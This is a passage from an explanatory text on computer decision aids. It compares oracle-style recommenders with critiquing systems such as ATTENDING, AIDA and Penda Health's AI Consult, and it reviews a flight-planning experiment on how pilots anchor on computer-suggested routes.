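An oracle can also raise average accuracy even when the person uses it poorly. Suppose a mechanic working alone finds the right fault in 650 of 1,000 trucks, and a program finds it in 800. When she works with the program, she wrongly rejects 10 percent of its correct answers and fails to find the fault in those trucks. She spots half of its wrong answers and finds the true fault in 60 percent of those trucks. The second column repeats the calculation for a better program, with her habits unchanged.

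| Out of 1,000 trucks | Program right 800 times | Program right 950 times |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers she wrongly rejects | 80 | 95 |
| Wrong answers she spots and puts right | 60 | 15 |
| Faults found by the two together | 780 | 870 |

The technician finds far more faults with either program than she did alone, so the aid would look successful in a before-and-after comparison. But she would find even more by accepting every answer. Her interventions reduce the total by 20 trucks with the first program and by 80 with the better one. If she cut her wrongful rejections from 10 percent to 2 percent, she and the first program would together find 844 faults, more than the program finds alone. Woods asked for this sort of joint performance, but nothing in the oracle's design helps her reach it.

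Woods suggested describing the filtering task with signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well a person can tell right answers from wrong ones and how much evidence the person needs before rejecting one. In the example, rejecting an answer helps only if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the technician's 60 percent chance of then finding the fault, exceeds the chance that it is right. To justify rejection, a warning sign must be about 7 times as common with wrong answers as with right ones for the first program, and about 32 times as common for the second. As a program becomes more accurate, its user therefore has to be better at recognizing wrong answers but sees fewer of them to learn from.

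In related work with Sorkin, Woods modelled an automatic alarm followed by a human decision-maker. The pair could do significantly better or worse than the alarm alone. Their performance depended largely on how readily the alarm sounded, how busy the person was and how the person monitored it. Even an alarm that was good at detecting trouble quickly lost its value as evidence if it was biased towards reporting trouble. Woods concluded that people should treat the machine's output as testimony to weigh with other evidence.

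### Evidence without a verdict

Modern machine-learning systems often work like the old oracles, recommending an answer and sometimes generating an explanation to support it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this approach "recommend and defend". *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) warns that people left with so little control may distrust the system altogether or rely on it too much. These two responses are close to the two ways out of Woods's double bind.

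In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the program need not recommend anything. It can help the user rule out unlikely options or think of new ones. The user then decides which hypotheses to explore and when, and can ask for the evidence for and against a hypothesis or the evidence that favours it over a particular rival. The proposal draws on a theory that people make sense of a situation by forming a provisional account, testing it against what they observe and adjusting it.

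One way to supply such evidence is to calculate its weight. The weight of an observation is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability if the hypothesis is true to its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a silent fuel pump is eight times as likely when the pump has failed as when it has not. Its weight, in base 2, is +3. If a recent drive through deep water is a quarter as likely among trucks with failed pumps as among other trucks that will not start, its weight is −2. If the two observations are independent under each hypothesis, their total weight is +1, which doubles the odds of a failed pump. If those odds began at one to four, they are now one to two, and the pump is still probably sound. The mechanic can see that the drive through water counts against a failed pump and investigate the water.

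In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a program based on weight of evidence, which gave people evidence for and against hypotheses. They compared it with a program that recommended answers and one that gave only explanations. People who received the evidence made more accurate decisions than either comparison group, relied less on the program, and used it in a substantially different way. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) adds that the decisions took no longer.

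People who received evidence were slightly more prone to under-reliance than those who received recommendations, meaning that they made too little use of the machine when it could have helped. They caught more of its errors but also rejected a few more of its correct answers. Accuracy rose overall, so the tradeoff was worthwhile in these experiments, but it might not be with a much more accurate machine. Tim Miller was also one of the researchers, so the result needs independent replication.

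Researchers have since applied the idea in medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* presents a tool that uses images of skin cancer to show evidence for and against different diagnoses, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* applies the framework in a long-running clinical case study. A demonstration and a case study can show whether such a tool fits clinical work, but measuring its effect on diagnoses requires comparing clinicians who use it with clinicians who use something else.

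With evaluative AI, the mechanic also depends on the hypotheses that she or the program can come up with. If she thinks only of the pump and the battery, she may carefully collect evidence about both and never test the fuel. The program could suggest water in the tank only if its designers or training data had covered that fault.

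## ATTENDING and AIDA: machines that review human plans

A critiquing system reviews a plan or decision that a person has already proposed. The mechanic would tell such a program that she planned to replace the fuel pump, and the program would comment on that plan. If it found no fault, she would carry on without having to consider a competing diagnosis.

Perry Miller's *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983) described ATTENDING, an early program that reviewed an anesthetist's plan for an operation. Miller objected that programs built to simulate a physician's decisions end up telling physicians how to practise medicine. He argued that reviewing the physician's own plan had potential social, medical and medicolegal advantages. Anesthesia suited this approach because competent anesthetists often prepare the same patient in different ways, so a program that accepted only one plan would often reject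 others over differences in preference.

### How ATTENDING reviewed a plan

The anesthetist used menus to enter details of the patient, the operation and the proposed plan. The plan covered any drugs given beforehand, induction (putting the patient to sleep), intubation (placing a breathing tube) and maintenance (keeping the patient asleep).

Rennels and Miller (1988), in *Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care*, explain that ATTENDING stored the possible approaches as a set of networks whose links are actions, such as giving a particular drug. A high-level network offers the choice between general and regional anesthesia. Lower-level networks cover the decisions within each choice, and a complete plan is one path through the networks. The designer therefore doesn't have to write out every combination of actions. With three ways to intubate, four to induce and five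 to maintain anesthesia, the designer describes 12 actions and the program can consider 60 combinations.

Every action had a list of the risks it posed in different kinds of patient. ATTENDING first assessed these risks roughly, then refined the assessment with "contextual preference rules". It looked for other routes with fewer risks. Finally, a text-writing routine assembled stored words and sentence fragments into a critique of the plan and any alternatives worth discussing.

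In one case, a man with a history of severe asthma needs an operation and may also be hypovolemic, meaning that he has too little blood in circulation. The anesthetist proposes to induce anesthesia with thiopental. ATTENDING checks the drug's listed risks against both conditions and finds that it might tighten an asthmatic's airways and might cause low blood pressure in someone short of blood. The program then examines the other ways to induce anesthesia and finds that ketamine avoids both problems, because it supports blood pressure and widens the airways. The written critique describes these risks and advantages and leaves the choice to the anesthetist.

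Ketamine's effect on blood pressure helps this patient, but it would count against the drug in someone whose pressure was already dangerously high. A program therefore has to compare the drugs for each patient instead of relying on a fixed ranking.

A related program, VQ-ATTENDING, reviewed the settings of a mechanical ventilator and also reasoned about the goals of treatment. Rennels and Miller give the example of a patient with raised pressure inside the skull and very little oxygen in the blood. The physician proposes to keep the supplied gas at 60 percent oxygen and slightly increase the pressure the ventilator maintains between breaths. The program's critique begins with the goals it has inferred, which are first to get enough oxygen into the blood and second to avoid oxygen toxicity and high ventilator pressure. It then suggests trying pure oxygen before raising the ventilator pressure,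 because raising that pressure might worsen the pressure in the skull.

Stating the goals first lets a physician see whether she disagrees with them or only with the program's way of achieving them. Rennels and Miller did not settle what the program should do when the physician's goals differed from its own, though they suggested that it could critique her goals too.

Perry Miller's group used ATTENDING experimentally to teach anesthesia residents. Neither program entered clinical use, and Rennels and Miller describe both as research prototypes. The worked cases show that a program could produce a sensible critique, but they give no evidence that reading one improved anesthetists' later plans.

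### Turning ONCOCIN into a critic

ONCOCIN, the chemotherapy adviser in Stanford's cancer clinic, at first recommended treatments for physicians to accept or change. In *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues describe its two main parts, a Reasoner that applied the rules and an Interviewer that handled the physician's screen.

Physicians had complained about having to override ONCOCIN when its recommendation differed only slightly from the treatment they intended to give. In *Adapting a Consultation System to Critique User Plans* (1983), Langlotz and Shortliffe described a critiquing version in which the physician entered a treatment first. The program then compared it with the Reasoner's own and explained the significant differences.

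Suppose the rules call for 75 percent of the standard dose because the patient's white cell count is low. A physician who prefers 70 percent would have had to correct the original program, but could enter that dose in the new version without drawing a critique. If she entered the full dose because she had overlooked the blood count, the critique would point it out. Both versions use the same medical knowledge, but the new one takes up her time only when the disagreement matters.

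Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, calls this differential critiquing, because the program compares the user's proposal with a standard solution. In analytical critiquing, the program evaluates features of the proposal itself, which is closer to what ATTENDING did when it looked up the risks of thiopental. A differential critic needs a complete solution to compare against. ONCOCIN already had one, so its builders could turn it into a critic without starting again. An analytical critic can allow for several schools of thought, since its designers don't have to pick one correct answer.

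### Inferring what the physician is trying to do

Doses are easy to compare, but many medical decisions make sense only in light of a purpose the physician hasn't stated. Van der Lei (1991) argued in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* that anyone who critiques a treatment has to reconstruct the intentions and reasoning of the physician who chose it.

Van der Lei built HyperCritic, which commented on how Dutch general practitioners treated high blood pressure. It took all its data from the practice's computerised records and asked the physician no questions, which removed the burden of data entry that had worried MYCIN's builders. But a record may show that a physician stopped a drug without showing why. The patient's blood pressure might have improved, or the drug might have made the patient dizzy. Van der Lei warned that using data collected for one purpose for another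 requires great care.

Intentions are even harder to follow in an emergency. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had spent almost ten years developing TraumAID, which planned the early care of patients with penetrating wounds to the chest or abdomen. Gertner (1994) reports in *Critiquing* that expert judges found the care that patients actually received unacceptable in 14 of 97 cases, compared with 4 of 97 for TraumAID's plans.

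Gertner thought it unreasonable to expect physicians to abandon their own judgment and follow TraumAID's plan, even though those figures might seem to favour doing so. A surgeon also doesn't need a list of recommendations while her own management is going well, and if she departs from the list, it doesn't help her with the course she has chosen. Gertner therefore built TraumaTIQ, a critiquing module for TraumAID.

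She illustrates the kind of advice she wanted with a resident treating a man who has been shot in the abdomen and is losing blood rapidly. The resident orders a CT scan to find the source of the bleeding. A senior colleague points out that an abdominal X-ray would give the same information sooner, and that a chest X-ray would show whether the bullet had travelled upward. To give similar advice, TraumaTIQ infers a goal from the order, compares the resident's way of reaching it with TraumAID's, discards trivial differences and writes a short comment. Staff must order a scan before they can perform it, so a quick comment can still change what they do.

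Gertner's (1996) dissertation, *Critiquing*, compared TraumaTIQ's comments on 97 actual management plans with those of three trauma experts. The program made 70.27 percent of the comments that two or more experts had made, and 48.3 percent of those that only one had made. Both percentages are shares of the experts' comments, so they don't measure how many comments the program made that no expert thought worth making, which would also matter to a surgeon treating a bleeding patient.

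### AIDA in the blood bank

Researchers tested critiquing more directly with AIDA, the Antibody Identification Assistant. Before a transfusion, a blood bank technologist may need to identify a patient's antibodies against other people's red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells whose antigens (surface markers) are known and checks which react.

If a sample carrying antigen E doesn't react, the technologist can usually rule out the antibody against E, because that antibody should have caused a reaction. If a sample without E does react, the patient has some other antibody but may also have the one against E. A technologist who rules out the antibody against E on this evidence has made an error that a program can catch at once.

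*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, put online by its journal in 2020) describes a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. One version of the program completed subtasks automatically when the technologist asked. The other monitored and critiqued technologists as they did the analysis themselves. The automatic version led to 29 percent more errors.

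The result fits Woods's worry about people who receive a machine's answer without working through the reasoning themselves. For example, a weak antibody may fail to produce a visible reaction, and a program that applies the usual rule will cross that antibody off. A technologist who receives the finished list may never look closely at the sample that should have raised doubts, while one who works through the samples has at least looked at each of them. But this was a pilot, and the 29 percent is a relative figure, which could describe a rise from 100 errors to 129 or from 7 to 9.

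In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (1995), Guerlain, Smith and colleagues compared technologists who used the critiquing version with a control group without decision support. The group with the critic had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate across four test cases. In the researchers' 1999 controlled study, the critic eliminated misdiagnosis in three of the four cases.

The remaining case seems to have been one that AIDA's knowledge didn't fully cover, and some technologists still got it wrong with the critic running. In such a case, a critic may miss an error, whereas an oracle may give a wrong answer. Technologists who have done their own analysis have some chance of noticing the error themselves, unless they have come to treat the absence of a warning as approval.

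### Objections to critiquing, and the designers' replies

A critic can take more work to build than an ordinary expert system. Hagglund points out that it must know enough to solve the problem and also be able to comment on many other ways of solving it. But he also argues that a critic can be useful while its knowledge is still partial. A program that knows only about drug allergies can check a treatment plan for them, even though it couldn't produce the plan itself. The extra work therefore depends on how much of the plan the designers want the program to judge.

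A program that reviews plans may comment too much. Almost any plan differs in some way from the one the program would have chosen, and a physician who has to read about every difference will stop reading. Gertner's solution was to leave out anything the physician already knew, anything commonly known among users, and differences of preference. Designers can also set a higher threshold for comments, but the program then reports fewer real errors. Physicians frequently override drug alerts, which suggests that hospitals have not always set the right threshold.

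Even a useful comment interrupts the physician, and it can come at the wrong time. It may point out a step the physician was about to take anyway, or arrive after the patient has already had the drug. HyperCritic and TraumaTIQ reduced one kind of interruption by working from what staff were already recording or ordering. Gertner also wanted the critique to change as new orders and test results came in, so that the physician would not receive outdated advice.

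Critiquing is less helpful to someone who has no plan. Gertner modeled it as a conversation between two experts or near-experts, which doesn't fit a resident who doesn't know where to start. A critic that accepts partial plans helps a little, because the resident has to propose only the next step. A differential critic could also show its own solution on request, but it would then be acting as an oracle. A later experiment with airline pilots showed the drawbacks of giving people a machine's plan before they have formed their own. Evaluative AI has a similar difficulty when the user can't think of a hypothesis to explore.

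Critiquing programs are also brittle, as AIDA's fourth case suggests. Hagglund responds that a program with partial knowledge can warn the user about the quality and reliability of its comments. This works when designers know where the gaps are, such as when a program has no knowledge about children. Cases that look ordinary but break an assumption in the rules are much harder to label in advance.

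### AI Consult at Penda Health

AI Consult, a recent version of the approach, uses a language model in place of hand-written rules to review clinicians' decisions during a visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship.

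Penda had already tried a rule-based system that gave reminders for some common conditions. Within 12 months, while other quality programmes were also running, adherence to guidelines rose from 40 percent to more than 90 percent. But the rules covered too few of the problems patients brought to the clinics. In 2024 Penda introduced a first version of AI Consult, which gave feedback when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60 percent of visits.

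The second version runs automatically. When the clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o along with local guidelines and examples. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green produces a tick, yellow produces a bell that the clinician can ignore, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged.

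Penda's team had the same problems with timing and excess comments as the designers of earlier systems. They first considered checking the record only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient and were uncomfortable changing them. Early versions also gave too many red warnings about missing details of the patient's history. At one stage, acknowledging a warning triggered another check of the unfinished notes, which could produce another warning. The team relaxed the thresholds, fixed the loop and cut the average response time to under three seconds. They chose GPT-4o partly because slower reasoning models could not have given feedback in time to be useful.

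Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025, with 57 clinicians in the AI group and 49 in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. The software ran silently in the comparison group so the researchers could see which warnings it would have given.

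A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The results below come from the main period of the study, which began on 1 March. The error rates are calculated from the reported reductions and the number of visits needed to avert one error.

| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Approximate error rate without the tool | Approximate error rate with it |
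|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 28% | 19% |
| Ordering tests | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 57% | 49% |

The random assignment and blinded ratings make this stronger evidence about everyday use than there was for earlier critics. The size of the benefit is less certain. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance about whether it contained an error. They also judged visits from the written record, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the apparent improvement in history-taking may be better note-taking. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff took part in the analysis.

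In the critic's first month, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both the AI group and the comparison group ended with an unresolved red warning, and the reduction in treatment errors was too small to distinguish from zero. The software was slow, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone for medication. Penda then improved the software, coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions and showed each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The rate of unresolved warnings fell to 20 percent in the AI group, while it stayed at 40 percent in the comparison group.

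That rate is a risky target because some of the warnings deserved to be overridden. Physician raters accepted more than half of the diagnoses that got a final verdict of red from the tool, finding an error in 46.2 percent of them. They found an error in 20.5 percent of those with a green verdict. One clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Pressure to clear every warning could push clinicians to change sound decisions, although treatment errors did fall overall while Penda was applying that pressure.

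The tool may also have taught clinicians something. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent in the AI group and held steady in the comparison group. This is the opposite of the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared, which makes sense because clinicians still did the work and got feedback on it. The drop could partly reflect clinicians learning what to write to avoid a red warning. Nobody tested how they performed after losing access to the tool.

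Reviewing plans also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 minutes in the comparison group. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the comparison group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Only about 40 percent of patients answered. Penda's safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. They did include the death of an infant for whom the tool had issued several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Warnings were not reliably visible that early in the study, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

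A second trial, which began four days after the first study ended, was designed to measure patient outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. According to the medical news outlet ReachMD, experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients with AI support and 2.0 percent without. The difference was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe and says it improved the quality of clinical decisions. ReachMD adds that it lowered antibiotic-related costs.

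Better decisions may have done little for most of these patients because few were likely to get worse anyway. A critic could still matter a great deal to an individual patient. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a child's condition that she would otherwise have missed. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. If such catches are rare, they will be hard to detect in a trial of this size. According to the clinical reference service epocrates, researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest improvement in outcomes in a setting like this.

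## The flight-planning experiment: the computer's plan shown first

Many planning tools show a finished plan before the person has worked on the problem, whereas a critiquing system waits for the person's plan. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how seeing the computer's plan first affects people's judgment. Thirty airline pilots rerouted four simulated flights around bad weather, using a program that proposed routes automatically, on request or not at all. In a related comparison by AIDA's designers, blood bank technologists made more errors when the program completed subtasks than when it critiqued their work.

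### The Flight Planning Testbed

Crews rarely fly an airline's original plan exactly. A storm may grow where nobody forecast it, traffic may hold the aircraft below its planned altitude, or an airport may close. The crew then has to agree on a new route with air traffic control and the airline's dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground.

The researchers built the Flight Planning Testbed, which ran on a Macintosh with two colour screens. One screen held a map of the United States showing the aircraft, its route and either the current weather or the forecast for an hour later. The other listed each leg of the route with its altitude and expected turbulence, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, fuel remaining and distance. Once a pilot had a route, the program calculated the most fuel-efficient altitudes.

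All three versions had these displays. They differed in how a new route got onto the map.

| Version | Where a new route comes from |
|---|---|
| Sketching | The pilot clicks on one navigation point after another, and the program fills in altitudes, times and fuel |
| On request | The pilot can sketch, or set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them |
| Automatic | The pilot has both of those tools, but the case opens with a suggested route that avoids all forecast turbulence and precipitation |

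The pilots were all men, came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten of them to each version. A session lasted three hours, about half of it training. Every pilot then worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. The researchers told pilots in the automatic group that they could accept the suggested route, keep the original one or develop their own.

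### Cheyenne to San Antonio

In the third case, the aircraft is two minutes out of Cheyenne on its way to San Antonio. Thunderstorms are scattered over a wide area ahead, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet. The aircraft can't climb above 33,000 feet, and one of the tallest storms is directly on its route. The researchers based the weather on real data.

If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the program suggested a western detour. If the pilot allowed neither, it suggested an eastern detour through a gap between two large, severe storms. The automatic version always started with the stricter limits, so its pilots saw the eastern detour on the map as soon as they opened the case.

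That route was poor because summer thunderstorms in Texas are very volatile, and the two storms could easily have grown together and closed the gap. The route also passed very close to where an intense storm was forecast. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it treated a storm that was due to stop just short of the route the same as no storm at all.

Suppose one route has a clear forecast but a 20 percent chance that storms will close it and force an hour's detour, while another is certain to take ten minutes longer. A program that treats the forecast as certain calculates no delay on the first route and chooses it. Allowing for the chance of closure gives that route an average delay of twelve minutes, so the second is better, even without considering the danger.

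Layton and colleagues chose the case because the program handled it badly. They wanted to know whether pilots who saw its suggestion first would fail to use their knowledge of how unreliable such forecasts are.

| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Chose another route | Worked out more than one general direction in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
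| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The fourfold difference that Smith and colleagues highlight in the project's NASA report comes from four pilots choosing the eastern route in one group and one in the other, who drew it himself without any suggestion. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for these choices. If five of the 20 pilots would have chosen the eastern route whichever version they used, randomly dividing the pilots into two groups of ten would produce a split at least as uneven as four to one about 30 percent of the time, so the fourfold difference is weak evidence that the version affected their choices.

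Surprisingly, as the last column shows, nine of the ten pilots who got an automatic suggestion worked out an alternative in another direction, more than in either other group and a statistically significant difference. So most of them didn't simply approve what they were shown, yet four pilots in the group still ended up with the poor route.

### What the pilots looked at

The think-aloud recordings suggest how this happened. One pilot in the automatic group started by comparing the eastern route with the original plan, before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route, saw that the program predicted moderate turbulence over its last third, rejected it, and accepted the eastern route. In the debriefing, he said he preferred the western one.

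Several others in the automatic group did much the same. They checked the western route, rejected it over a single fault and returned to the computer's suggestion without looking for other options.

The western route's fault was easier to see than the eastern route's. The screen described the western route's turbulence in plain words. The eastern route's main fault was that the forecast might be wrong. The program didn't take that into account, so nothing on the screen showed it, and a pilot had to think of it himself. A pilot who conscientiously checked both routes against the display could still conclude that the eastern one was cleaner.

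A pilot using the on-request version handled the same turbulence differently. He asked for a route with no turbulence or precipitation, got the eastern one, and kept examining the weather. He then sketched a western route, found the turbulence, and raised the altitude on the affected leg instead of abandoning the route. After comparing two western variants, he chose one, knowing he might have to change it as the weather developed.

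The pilot who chose the eastern route without a suggestion planned it one leg at a time. From Pueblo he preferred Amarillo to Tucumcari because it was farther from a storm, and from Amarillo he again picked the next point that looked best. These local choices led him into the gap, and he never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. He also used the forecast map to plan the first part of the flight, although the current map showed no storms south of Pueblo. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

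Sketching helped more in the first case, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, with a line of thunderstorms across its path. All 30 pilots went north of the storms. Nine of the ten pilots in the on-request group and nine of the ten in the automatic group took the program's route, which turned back towards the destination close to the storm. Only two of the ten in the sketching group chose that route, a statistically significant difference, while six stayed farther north.

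The sketchers had to choose a next point where the airways divided, so they zoomed in. The enlarged map showed that one leg ran close to the forecast storm, and several sketchers then wondered what would happen if the storm moved farther than predicted. Pilots who received a complete route did not have to make this choice. Eighteen of these 20 pilots judged the route fine from the national map, without studying the fork. Only five of the ten pilots in the automatic group displayed the airways, compared with all ten sketchers.

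Both northern routes were reasonable, so overlooking the fork did no harm here. But it shows how a finished plan can remove the small decisions that would have led the pilot to consider uncertainty, and the pilot may not realise there is any to consider.

The researchers had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they hadn't predicted it for this flight because they had overlooked the storm's possible movement themselves. They concluded that designers need to work out how people might reason through particular scenarios, and then test real users to catch what they missed.

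They also thought that "pilots relied on the machine too much" was too shallow an explanation for such results. A designer can't tell from it what to change. It is more useful to know that pilots missed a hazard because nothing led them to enlarge one part of the map.

### Where the suggestions helped

The second case was a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, blocked by a solid line of thunderstorms. The detours to the north and south were almost the same length, but the northern one had tailwinds and the southern one had headwinds. All ten pilots in the automatic group went north, as did nine of ten in the on-request group. Four of the ten in the sketching group went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel.

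Three sketchers never opened the wind map, so they did not know about the headwinds. The program's route calculations included wind even when the pilot overlooked it, which is the reverse of the San Antonio case.

Sketching could also be slow and waste fuel. On the San Antonio flight, two sketchers each made six attempts at a route before settling on one. Another went east around the entire storm system and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route would have needed. On the Portland flight, two sketchers left the original route later than they should have, which also used extra fuel.

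In the fourth case, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, an isolated storm near Dallas was drifting north-east. The northern route was about three minutes quicker and used 368 pounds less fuel, a saving of roughly 2 percent, but the southern route followed the pilots' usual rule of passing upwind of a storm. Seven pilots in the automatic group took the suggested northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

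Ten of the 30 pilots chose the southern route there, and some said they were trading a little time and fuel for safety. The researchers had no objective basis for calling that choice wrong. A program's suggestion of the northern route reflects a judgment about how much caution is worth, but the pilot sees only the route on the map.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 99 of 100 flights are like the Oakland case and one is like the San Antonio case. If the experiment's percentages held, automatic suggestions would save an average of 3.2 minutes on each of the 99 flights, or about five hours in total. They would also make the remaining flight 30 percentage points more likely to take the poor route. An airline that looked only at punctuality would consider the program a success. Its overall value would also depend on how dangerous the poor route was and how often the program suggested one,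 neither of which the experiment measured.

In the other three cases, Layton and colleagues considered every plan the pilots chose acceptable, whichever version of the program the pilot had used. The pilots also liked the program, and one joked that they would have it made if it could show the lunch menu too.

### Early suggestions, or suggestions at all

The sketching program never proposed anything, while the automatic program proposed a route before the pilot had started. The contrast between four pilots and one therefore doesn't separate the effect of proposing a route from the effect of proposing it first.

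Comparing the automatic and on-request versions better shows the effect of timing, since both could generate the same routes. On the San Antonio flight, four pilots in the automatic group and three in the on-request group chose the poor route. On the Portland flight, nine in each group chose the program's route. These choices don't show that presenting a plan first is much worse than supplying it on request.

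The comparison is still imperfect because pilots could ask the program for a route at any point. One pilot on the Portland flight had already decided to go north when he asked, and said the result was about what he had in mind. Others asked after only a brief look at the weather, so for them the two versions were nearly the same.

A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same poor route, half of them at the start and half after they had committed to their own plan. It would also need to include good routes, because a delay that helps people reject poor routes might also make them reject good ones.

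The fixed order of cases may also have affected the results. By the third case, pilots in the automatic group had already seen two reasonable suggestions, which may have led them to trust the next one. Pilots who saw the poor suggestion first might have been warier throughout. Research on algorithm aversion makes this plausible, since it found that people lost confidence in a model after seeing its mistakes. Varying the order between pilots would have shown whether it mattered.

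Nobody flew the routes, so the researchers judged their quality from the weather and their own knowledge of flying. That seems fair for a gap between severe thunderstorms, but no outcome confirmed their judgment. Each pilot worked alone, without the first officer or dispatcher who might have objected to the eastern route. But he also had no cockpit to run or passengers to reassure, so he may have checked more carefully than he would have in the air.

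The team later repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who used the same program. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes this study, which examined when computer-generated plans influence dispatchers, for better or worse, and how the plans change their reasoning.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, covered both the dispatchers and the pilots. They found that showing a recommendation early in a person's own evaluation could significantly affect how that person assessed the situation and judged the alternatives.

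The 1997 paper mainly examines what it calls the usual safety valve for a brittle program, which is having a person make the final decision. This works only if the person can detect a problem that the program can't. If the program's suggestion also shapes how the person understands the situation, both may miss the same problem.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who did much of the early research on automation bias in the 1990s, described people using automated cues instead of looking for and weighing information.

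Only part of this fits the San Antonio case. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out another direction, so most of those who accepted the poor route had searched for alternatives. They went wrong in how they weighed what they found. Anchoring seems a closer description, because they kept the suggested route as the default and needed a reason to switch. But the experiment can't separate anchoring from the simpler explanation that the screen showed the western route's fault but not the eastern route's.

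The pilots' experience didn't protect them. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a pilot's performance and the amount or type of flying they had done. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review similarly found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training or instructions could not prevent it.

The good result on the Oakland flight and the poor one on the San Antonio flight also resemble a broader pattern called the lumberjack effect, which emerged from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. According to *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020), a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails.

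Jamieson and Skraaning questioned in 2019 whether the claim applies to complex work outside the laboratory. Wickens and colleagues replied that their critics had found no effect from the degree of automation and so had not properly tested the claim. The flight study can't settle this argument because, although it used professional pilots and realistic weather, it was a short session at a desk.

### Designing a better suggestion

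Layton and colleagues considered it too simple to respond by making people do more of the planning themselves. Sketching had led one pilot to the poor eastern route and others to miss the wind. Pilots who sketched sometimes had too much to search through, which is a different problem from Bainbridge's ironies of automation, where operators are left with too little to do.

The researchers suggested that the program could find the best route in each general direction and have the pilot choose between them. On the San Antonio flight, the map would have opened with an eastern and a western route. Comparing the two might have prompted the pilot to ask which would be safer if the forecast were wrong. But this may not be enough, since several pilots in the automatic group had both routes in front of them and still chose the eastern one.

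Another proposal was to let pilots hide any airway with more than light turbulence, so the map showed only the segments they were willing to use. This would make sketching easier while still letting the pilot choose the route. It would not help with the San Antonio storms unless the program also hid segments that were safe only if the forecast was exactly right.

The researchers' most direct remedy was for the program to warn pilots when a route passed too close to a developing storm. The program could also withhold such a route. A warning would have shown pilots the eastern route's main fault, and with the second change the program would not have suggested that route. The researchers cautioned that pilots might still fixate on the program's suggestions and miss a better route, or fail to notice when all of the suggestions were poor.

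Airlines have since put route suggestions into daily use. Aerospace America reports that Alaska Airlines tried a program called Flyways for six months from mid-2020. It suggests improvements while dispatchers are planning a route, such as a small change that would catch a better wind and save seven minutes. The dispatchers accepted only 32 percent of its suggestions, but the airline evidently found the program useful, because it then signed a multiyear contract. As with drug alerts, the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the dispatchers turned down the right suggestions.

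## The ARPA-Rome planning initiative

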